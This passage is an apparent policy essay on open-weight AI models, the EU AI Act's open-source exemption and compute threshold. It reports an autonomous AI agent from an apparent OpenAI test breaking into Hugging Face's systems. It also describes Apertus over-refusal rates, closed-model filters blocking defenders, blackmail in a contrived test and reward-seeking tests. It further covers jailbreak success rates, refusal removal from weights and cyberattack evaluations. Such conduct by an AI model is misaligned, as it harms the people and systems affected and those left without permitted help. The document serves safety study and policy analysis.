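The licence information for Olmo 3 comes from VentureBeat's *Ai2’s Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, and the scores come from Islam and Zaman, who gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a score of three. Even the fully open releases have gaps. Olmo 3 got no credit for its account of total training compute. None of the 14 open-source releases in the study described its mix of languages well enough, including the first Apertus, whose training text covers more than 1,000 languages. Researchers can work out the mix from public data, but doing so takes a lot of effort.

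How much these extra files matter depends on what a researcher wants to find out.

| Question | What the researcher needs | Would a weights-only release be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model help with harmful requests? | Answers, and permission to test | Yes |
| What happens inside the model when it makes something up? | Weights | Yes |
| How easily can someone remove the safeguards? | Weights | Yes |
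| Which training examples caused a behaviour? | Training data and code | No |
| Did the test questions leak into training? | Training data | No |
| When did a behaviour first appear? | Intermediate checkpoints | No |

### Testing answers

Much safety research consists of sending prompts to a model and reading its responses. Ai2's *FairStress*, for example, tests for demographic differences in how models defend and explain decisions about people, even when the decisions themselves look fair. Researchers can run tests like this on a closed model through its ordinary interface.

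Swiss AI tested its 8-billion-weight model on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The model complied with 1.3% of direct requests and 31.5% when testers used human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. These results are a useful warning, and testers don't need the weights to get them. But, as *Apertus 1.5* acknowledges, benchmarks measure how often a model fails and don't explain why.

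Ai2's *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3* describes how players exploited the model's odd behaviours to break tests of whether it acts for other people's benefit. Ai2 argues that access to the model's internals can help researchers understand why such tests break.

### Looking inside and altering the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to detect something about what the model is doing. A hallucination probe, for example, is meant to detect when the model is making up a fact.

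Researchers had already built such a probe for Llama 3.1, but the same method failed at first on the smaller Apertus model. *Apertus 1.5* traces the failure to activations that grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After researchers corrected for this, the probe scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The work required both models' weights but not their training data.

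Access to the weights also lets testers find out what a model can do without its safeguards. Before release, Swiss AI makes versions of each candidate model with the tendency to refuse removed, and gives them to outside evaluators. It tests whether these versions help with chemical, biological and other weapons, since anyone who downloads the model could remove the refusals too. Swiss AI does not publish the detailed criteria for these tests because they could help an attacker. Full release doesn't have to mean publishing everything, and withholding these criteria seems sensible.

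Many people alter models without knowing what they were trained on. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026 were built on Alibaba's Qwen models, which are released as weights only. DeepSeek's release is roughly as useful as Ai2's for interpretability and fine-tuning, and the AI Act's condition that weights be public serves researchers well for both.

### Tracing behaviour to the training data

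The simplest way to connect a model's answer to its sources is to search the training data for matching text. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds long passages in the data that match parts of an answer word for word. GeekWire reports an update that extends the tool to Olmo 3's reasoning steps. A match proves that the passage was in the data, but not that it caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from many paraphrases.

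During preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to find the training examples responsible. Goodfire tested this by removing those examples and training the model again, which significantly reduced the behaviour. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to predict, before any training, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen.

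Ai2 (2026) presents Goodfire's work as an argument for open data, and says its releases let outsiders find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Ai2 has an interest in this conclusion, but it's right in this case, because nobody outside DeepSeek could repeat the experiment on V4.

It is less clear how well the method works in general. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee built a low-compute version of the stage in which Olmo 3 7B learns to follow instructions. They scored the training examples for their likely contribution to various unwanted behaviours, using probes, variants of Goodfire's approach, and another AI model that read every example. They then removed the top-scoring examples and retrained the model. For broad behaviours other than refusal, this often did worse than removing examples at random.

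*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, compared the later training of Gemini, Google's closed model, with Olmo's. Developers often have a "teacher" model write the example answers used to train a new model. Engels and Nanda found that two of Gemini's unwanted traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They don't yet know what in the data carries the traits.

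*Apertus 1.5* reports a similar puzzle, in which the model sometimes claims that another company made it, especially in less common languages. Swiss AI checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that gave the model another identity. It suspects the cause is AI-written text from the web or reasoning examples written by other models. Anyone can check the finding by searching the same data.

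Tracing therefore works for some narrow behaviours but, so far, rather badly for broad ones. The negative results may be more valuable for safety, because without them a developer might rely on filtering its data as a safeguard. Rosser and Lee could test this as outsiders only because Ai2 had published the data and a checkpoint from just before the training stage they wanted to study.

Researchers also use the much larger body of text from pretraining, the main stage of training. Matlin and Chakraborty at Georgia Tech studied where a model's social reasoning comes from. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they used influence functions to estimate how much each training document shaped a particular answer, then added up the estimates to see which kinds of document mattered. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach studied unlearning, the attempt to erase specific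 knowledge from a finished model. They counted how often facts appeared in the training data of an early OLMo and found that frequent facts were harder to erase. Krishnan told Ai2 that without models like Olmo, such studies are "either infeasible or irrelevant".

### Checking whether a test leaked into training

Ettinger and colleagues describe how leaked test questions have confused research on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In some experiments on open-weight models, meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones did. One explanation is that earlier training data already contained the test questions, so almost any further practice led the models to produce the answers. Researchers can't confirm this when the developer keeps the training data secret.

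For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed any overlap between a set of practice tasks and the earlier training data, then released the tasks and the software they used to find overlaps. The same approach would help with safety tests, such as public tests of a model's honesty.

### Seeing when a behaviour appears

Swiss AI used its own checkpoints to find out why Apertus 1.5 refuses so many requests. It tested the models on prompts that resemble harmful ones but are mostly innocent. The 8-billion-weight model refused 3.6% of these prompts after the stage that taught it to follow instructions, and 81.5% after the stages meant to align it with Swiss AI's values. The larger model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase came during preference training, though in the larger model reinforcement learning had already raised the rate to 24.7%. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so the final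 figures overstate the problem. Someone with only the finished weights could measure the high refusal rate but would have little idea which training stage to change.

Checkpoints also let researchers compare models over the course of training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints from each model's first trillion tokens to examine the order in which abilities emerge. It covers models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, all released with public checkpoints. Such a study could not have included Llama or DeepSeek's models, because their intermediate checkpoints are not public.

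Outsiders can also check claims that a large company makes about its own models. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking, or caring about whatever earns a reward in training rather than about the intended task. They gave checkpoints from different points in reinforcement learning invented documents about what the model's grader likes and what someone else, such as its users, likes, then tracked whom the model preferred to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the same effect. vigji did this as part of a course, which suggests that people without a large laboratory can run such checks.

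Research on checkpoints can take less compute with smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes five small models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints between them. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, so a university group could change the data and retrain the model from scratch.

### Whether the findings apply to stronger models

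Fully open models trail the strongest models, as *Apertus 1.5* acknowledges, but the gap is small in some comparisons. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the best Olmo 3 model scored 96.2% and Qwen 3 32B scored 95.4%. But on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Olmo scored 57.5% and Qwen 67.3%. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that a fully open model trained on AMD's chips performs as well as open-weight models that use a similar number of weights per token.

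But these comparisons are between fairly small models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 50 times as many weights as the largest Olmo 3, and the best closed models are stronger still. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an article from the Olmo team's side, argues that fully open models need to compete on performance and not just reproduce models from six to 12 months earlier. In October 2026 Ai2 released new training software for larger models, but training them also requires money for computing.

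The gap matters because some dangerous behaviours may appear only in capable models, or only after a lot of reinforcement learning. vigji's result could mean that reward-seeking is rare, or that Olmo 3 doesn't show it because the model is too small or had the wrong kind of training. Engels and Nanda chose traits that Gemini had and other models lacked, and researchers can't use Olmo to trace a trait it doesn't have.

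Methods probably carry over to closed models better than findings do. If outsiders show on Olmo that a way of tracing behaviour to training data works, or that it fails, a company can test the method on its own secret data, and a regulator could ask whether it has.

The weakness of fully open models also makes them safer to release. *Apertus 1.5* says that the main defence against malicious use of its models is their limited capability, not their training to refuse. A developer who fully released a much stronger model could not rely on that defence.

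### Permission to test

Researchers who have a model's files or an account may still lack legal permission to run some tests. The terms for closed models commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or generate harmful material, and safety testers have to try both. A company that notices may close the tester's account or, in principle, sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two commitments from AI companies as a remedy. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules for reporting faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research. To distinguish researchers from criminals posing as them, the company could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people, or offer a fair appeal after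 a suspension.

Researchers who download a model need only the legal protection, since they have no account to suspend. How much that protection matters depends on the licence. Apache 2.0 places no limits on use, so a researcher who tests whether Olmo will write malware doesn't need a promise of legal protection from Ai2. Someone who runs the same test on Llama may need Meta's approval, and users of Apertus have accepted a separate policy. The European Commission's guidelines let open-source licences restrict dangerous uses. The Commission could fix part of the problem quite easily by adding that any such restriction must exempt good-faith safety testing.

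A developer may withdraw its promise of a safe harbour, and the promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. Testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material may be a crime whatever the licence allows. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal safe harbour that would let authorised testers do this.

Training data raises its own legal questions, because a researcher who downloads trillions of tokens is copying other people's work. In the EU, universities and other research organisations may copy works to analyse them if they have lawful access, and a contract can't take that right away. Independent researchers, who have the least institutional support, also have a weaker legal right, because copyright owners can opt out.

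### The case for graded relief

Training the larger Olmo 3 took about 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate. That makes it a general-purpose model under the AI Act, well below the threshold for systemic risk, and its Apache licence should qualify it for the open-source exemption. DeepSeek's V4-Flash should qualify as well. Both developers would be exempt from the same duties, although only Ai2 has published its data, training code and checkpoints. Ai2 probably gains nothing from the exemption for its largest Olmicro model, because training took only about 8.5 × 10^22 operations and the Act's duties start at roughly 10^23.

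Legislators could instead lift each duty only where the release already supplies the information that duty requires. A developer that publishes only its weights would still have to document its data and training methods confidentially for the authorities, but could skip the separate documents for companies that build on the model. A fully open developer could skip both. It might also be allowed to submit its public list of datasets in place of the training-data summary. Swiss AI had to prepare that summary separately to follow the Commission's template.

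Private organisations already use graded ratings. Nextcloud, which makes collaboration software used by Germany's federal government, rates AI models partly on whether their training data is available. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reports that Olmo 3 got the top grade.

One argument for grading is that it would encourage fuller release, which Longpre and colleagues found has become less common among popular models. This is the weaker argument, because being spared from writing a few documents is too little to persuade a company to give away valuable data. The reward would also be tiny compared with the cost of building an open model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for Olmo 3 Think 32B would cost $2.75 million at market prices, and the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are putting $152 million into Ai2's open models.

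Publishing data also limits what a developer can use. Swiss AI excludes paywalled sources and anything licensed only for research or non-commercial use. When a website opts out of crawling, Swiss AI also drops pages that others had copied from it earlier. For one large collection of web pages with images, keeping only sites whose crawling rules were on record would have discarded about 96% of the material. Swiss AI instead removed only sites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2%. It still could not check opt-outs for datasets that no longer recorded where an image had appeared.

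A less cautious company would face a greater legal risk from publishing its training data, since any newspaper or novelist could search it for their own work. Under graded relief, many developers would therefore accept the paperwork and keep their data secret.

That would still be an improvement, and it is the better argument for grading. Authorities would get an account of the training data from developers who don't publish it, and fully open developers would be spared a duty they have in effect already met. A weights-only developer might stop releasing weights to avoid the documentation, which would harm interpretability research. This seems unlikely for large companies, because they would have to provide the same documents and more for a closed model.

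Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as publishing the data, which would revive the old dispute over the definition of open source. Ai2 provides the text itself, while Swiss AI mostly says where to find it. Requiring copies would therefore exclude Apertus, but if any list of sources were enough, developers could publish vague ones. A fair test would probably be whether someone else could assemble the same dataset from what the developer publishes.

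None of this would let safety researchers study the data behind DeepSeek's models, since only officials would receive the confidential documents. The EU could give researchers access by borrowing from its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to share some internal data with vetted researchers. A developer could let approved researchers search its training data for leaked test questions or dangerous material without publishing the data.

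## gpt-oss and the evidence on misuse of downloadable models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It kept the training data secret. Like DeepSeek's models, the gpt-oss models should qualify for the AI Act's exemption if their training compute is below the 10^25 threshold.

OpenAI also published a study of how much harm a determined attacker could do with the larger model. The exemption doesn't require such a study, but the results help show which features of a release affect misuse.

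### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open-weight models often report how frequently their models refuse harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the version the developer released. People can remove safeguards trained into downloadable weights. To imitate an attacker, the OpenAI researchers therefore made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

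OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. This is a demanding test, since most criminals have neither the skill nor the money.

In biology, the researchers used four tests of their own, covering fixing failed experiments, finding errors in laboratory instructions, practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more. In cybersecurity, the researchers used hacking puzzles from public competitions and five simulated computer networks, which a model had to attack in many steps.

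OpenAI researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the know-how test but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by very little. Its clearest lead was in fixing failed experiments, where even the unaltered version beat its rivals. Both versions were worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

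The safeguards' effect was clearest on the questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts.

Further training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. gpt-oss failed mostly for mundane reasons, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach. Removing the released version's refusals made no difference because it did not refuse the cybersecurity tasks in the first place.

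Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result, although SecureBio's tests also support it. The comparison may even exaggerate gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training. But they had little specialised data and used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and a good score doesn't show that someone could build a weapon.

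### Marginal risk

OpenAI relied heavily on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, even if they could do the same harm without it.

Marginal risk makes sense for judging a single release, since a developer can't undo what others have published, but it works badly as the only rule for a series of releases. Suppose each new model is two points better at a dangerous task than the last. Every developer could honestly argue that its release changed little, yet after ten releases anyone could download a model that was 20 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. DeepSeek's release policy has a similar weakness.

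The result also depends on what counts as already available. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and block it, so a closed model is not a full substitute for an open-weight one. Publishing weights that match an existing closed model can therefore still add a lot of risk.

### What a developer loses by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of a customer who is writing ransomware, update safeguards for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

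*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. They can publish a safer version later, but can't make anyone use it or delete the copies people already have.

The loss is less complete for very large models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to TechInformed, so many people will use it, like Muse Spark Open, through a hosting company that can monitor them. But a well-funded group, the kind of attacker OpenAI had in mind, can still rent servers and run its own copy.

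### What newer open-weight models can do

The gpt-oss results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could get through a simulated network without hints. A year later, Kimi K3 got through one, though only once in ten attempts.

That network, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17, according to a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

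AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Most real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The assessment also tested whether models could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, for 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

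Moonshot published the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with better defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

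Other evaluators have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with American ones in several fields. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on CAISI's earlier test of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index of cybersecurity tests from the research organisation Epoch AI.

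| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model or models it matched | Approximate gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | Leading US models of eight months earlier | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
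| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | Best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months | AISI |

The estimates differ partly because the evaluators use different tests. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that GLM-5.2 couldn't have seen in training.

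For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between closed and downloadable models in cybersecurity. The gap narrowed to four to seven months by July 2026, and AISI's latest results suggest that it has broadly held since. A steady gap means downloadable models are improving as fast as closed ones. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

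CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. The model also refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

These tests probably underestimate what an attacker could do. CAISI did not test versions with the built-in safeguards removed, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models. OpenAI's method was stricter in this respect.

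The newer evidence on biology is also more limited. CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, which is some evidence about its safeguards but little about how much it would help someone make a weapon.

### Removing dangerous text before training

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned what they want it to withhold. They could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach for biology. The team included researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models.

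The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small AI model to classify the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so it removed only about 5% of that stage's documents. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

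O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can get 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder format in which the model didn't see the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, and their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

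The researchers then tried to train the missing biology into the filtered models. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text undid the main alternative safeguard they tested, but didn't affect the filtered models. This is an important advantage for open-weight models, because honest users often fine-tune them and could weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

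The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. The models were small and much weaker than current ones, and multiple-choice questions about harmless biology are only a rough measure of danger.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount either, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to obtain. The questions and documents they used had cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

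Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. A model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text, but may learn a specific technique from only a few documents. This fits Rosser and Lee's disappointing results when they tried to filter broad behaviours out of Olmo 3.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model can still learn a lot from half a dataset.

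Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that its release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the models solved these shares of the tasks:

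| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

By this measure Moonshot succeeded, because the cuts lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, and AISI then found that it could do things on simulated networks that no earlier open-weight model had done. So a release may look harmless on one test but not on another.

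It is also unclear how durable the cuts are. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training, so the company probably removed material only from that stage. O'Brien and colleagues got their results by filtering the training text from the start.

### Whether publishing the data adds risk

As with DeepSeek's models, publishing the training data usually adds little misuse risk once the weights are public. The exception is when a developer has filtered out dangerous text, because the removed documents are a ready-made collection of what the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", apparently meaning the text they had removed. If a developer published both its final training data and the larger pool it started from, people could also recover the removed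 text by comparing them. Much of that text would already be public, but the collection would still save someone the time of finding it.

Publishing the text that remains after filtering is much safer, and would help researchers check a developer's claims. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. A sensible compromise is to publish the remaining data, explain the filter, and share the dangerous documents only with vetted researchers. The developer would have a good reason for being slightly less than fully open.

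### How open weights help defenders

The best argument for open weights in cybersecurity comes from a real attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent, apparently from a test at OpenAI, broke into systems at Hugging Face. Its staff sent records of many thousands of actions to leading closed models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out.

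Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company saying this also kept the attacker's data and related credentials from going elsewhere. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

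If lawmakers restricted open-weight models, serious attackers could still use copies they already had, or models of their own. Defenders who obeyed the law would have only tools that might refuse to help in an emergency. Open weights also let a hospital look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company, and nobody can withdraw the model during an incident.

Price matters too, especially for small organisations. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models always solved. At advertised prices, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's cost $12.50.

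Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its experience shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence. It doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Attackers also benefit from low prices, and GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would process attack code, which SaferAI counted against it. Closed-model companies could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, but small organisations might not get approval, and a team responding to a break-in wouldn't want to have to apply for it then.

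The argument is weaker for biology. Companies can often fix a flaw in their software within days of finding it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A model that is equally good at attack and defence could therefore do more net harm in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Which parts of a release matter for misuse

The risk of misuse depends mostly on whether the weights are public, combined with what the model can do. OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing gpt-oss in 2025 because it was not much more capable than other downloadable models. Justifying the release of a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would take much stronger evidence. Yet the AI Act's open-source exemption requires public weights and, below the threshold for systemic risk, doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

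Licence terms matter much less, because they restrict only people who follow them. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has a custom licence, but the licence did not affect how far the model got through AISI's simulated network.

Training data matters in narrower cases, mainly when it includes dangerous material that is hard to find elsewhere or that the developer deliberately kept from the model. Training code and intermediate checkpoints probably add little for most attackers, who can already use and alter the finished model, but they might matter more to a well-funded group that wants to train its own.

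Overly specific documentation can also help attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms and did not release the altered models. Other developers could publish worst-case results in the same way, giving regulators and researchers evidence about a model's danger without instructing attackers.

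## The EU compute threshold: when an open model loses the exemption

A model with systemic risk loses the AI Act's exemption even if its licence is fully open-source. This exclusion is the only part of the exemption that accounts for how dangerous a model might be, and in practice it depends mostly on the amount of compute used in training.

The provider of an open model with systemic risk must do all the paperwork that the exemption would otherwise waive. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and cyberattacks. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

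### How a model comes to have systemic risk

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it considers the model equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

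Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so notice may be due long before the model is finished. According to Recital 112, quoted by DATUREX, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because the necessary measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release.

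A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Because the most advanced models keep improving, an argument that fails this year might succeed for a similar model later.

The European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for a model to escape the classification, only as a way to fulfil the duties that come with it. This is sensible for refusals, which people can remove from downloaded weights. It seems harsher on developers who keep dangerous biology out of the training data, since O'Brien and colleagues found that this safeguard lasts much longer. But a model without that knowledge could be good at hacking, so its developer should still have to assess the other risks.

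Designation works much less well for open models than for closed ones. If the Commission designates a model because of its abilities, the provider's duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. By then, it may be too late to add safeguards to weights that the provider has already published.

### Estimating the compute

The Commission's formula counts six operations per weight for each training token, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

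The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large open-weight models use only some of their weights for each token, so the calculation should count only those active weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but only 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

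Using all 671 billion weights would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

The same calculation gives these results for other models, using the figures their developers published. It covers only the main stage of training.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
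| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

The only model above the threshold is Llama 3.1 405B, which is much weaker than the 2026 models. It is a dense model, so training it took about eight times as much compute per token as training DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Llama's licence already rules out the exemption, but crossing the threshold also subjects Meta to the safety duties.

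V4-Pro is too close to the threshold of 10^25 to tell whether it exceeds it. DeepSeek reports training the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, and later stages of training also count. If those stages took just over 6% as much compute as the main one, the total would exceed 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so an acceptable estimate for V4-Pro could fall on either side of the threshold.

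V4-Pro could also cross the threshold after release. The European Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model if they start from the same main training run, and it adds their compute to the total. An update could therefore end the exemption for a model that qualified at release.

When a developer doesn't publish the number of training tokens, outsiders can try to estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of processors by the training time in seconds, each processor's peak speed, and the share of that speed it achieved. OpenAI says the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its H100 example, this comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold.

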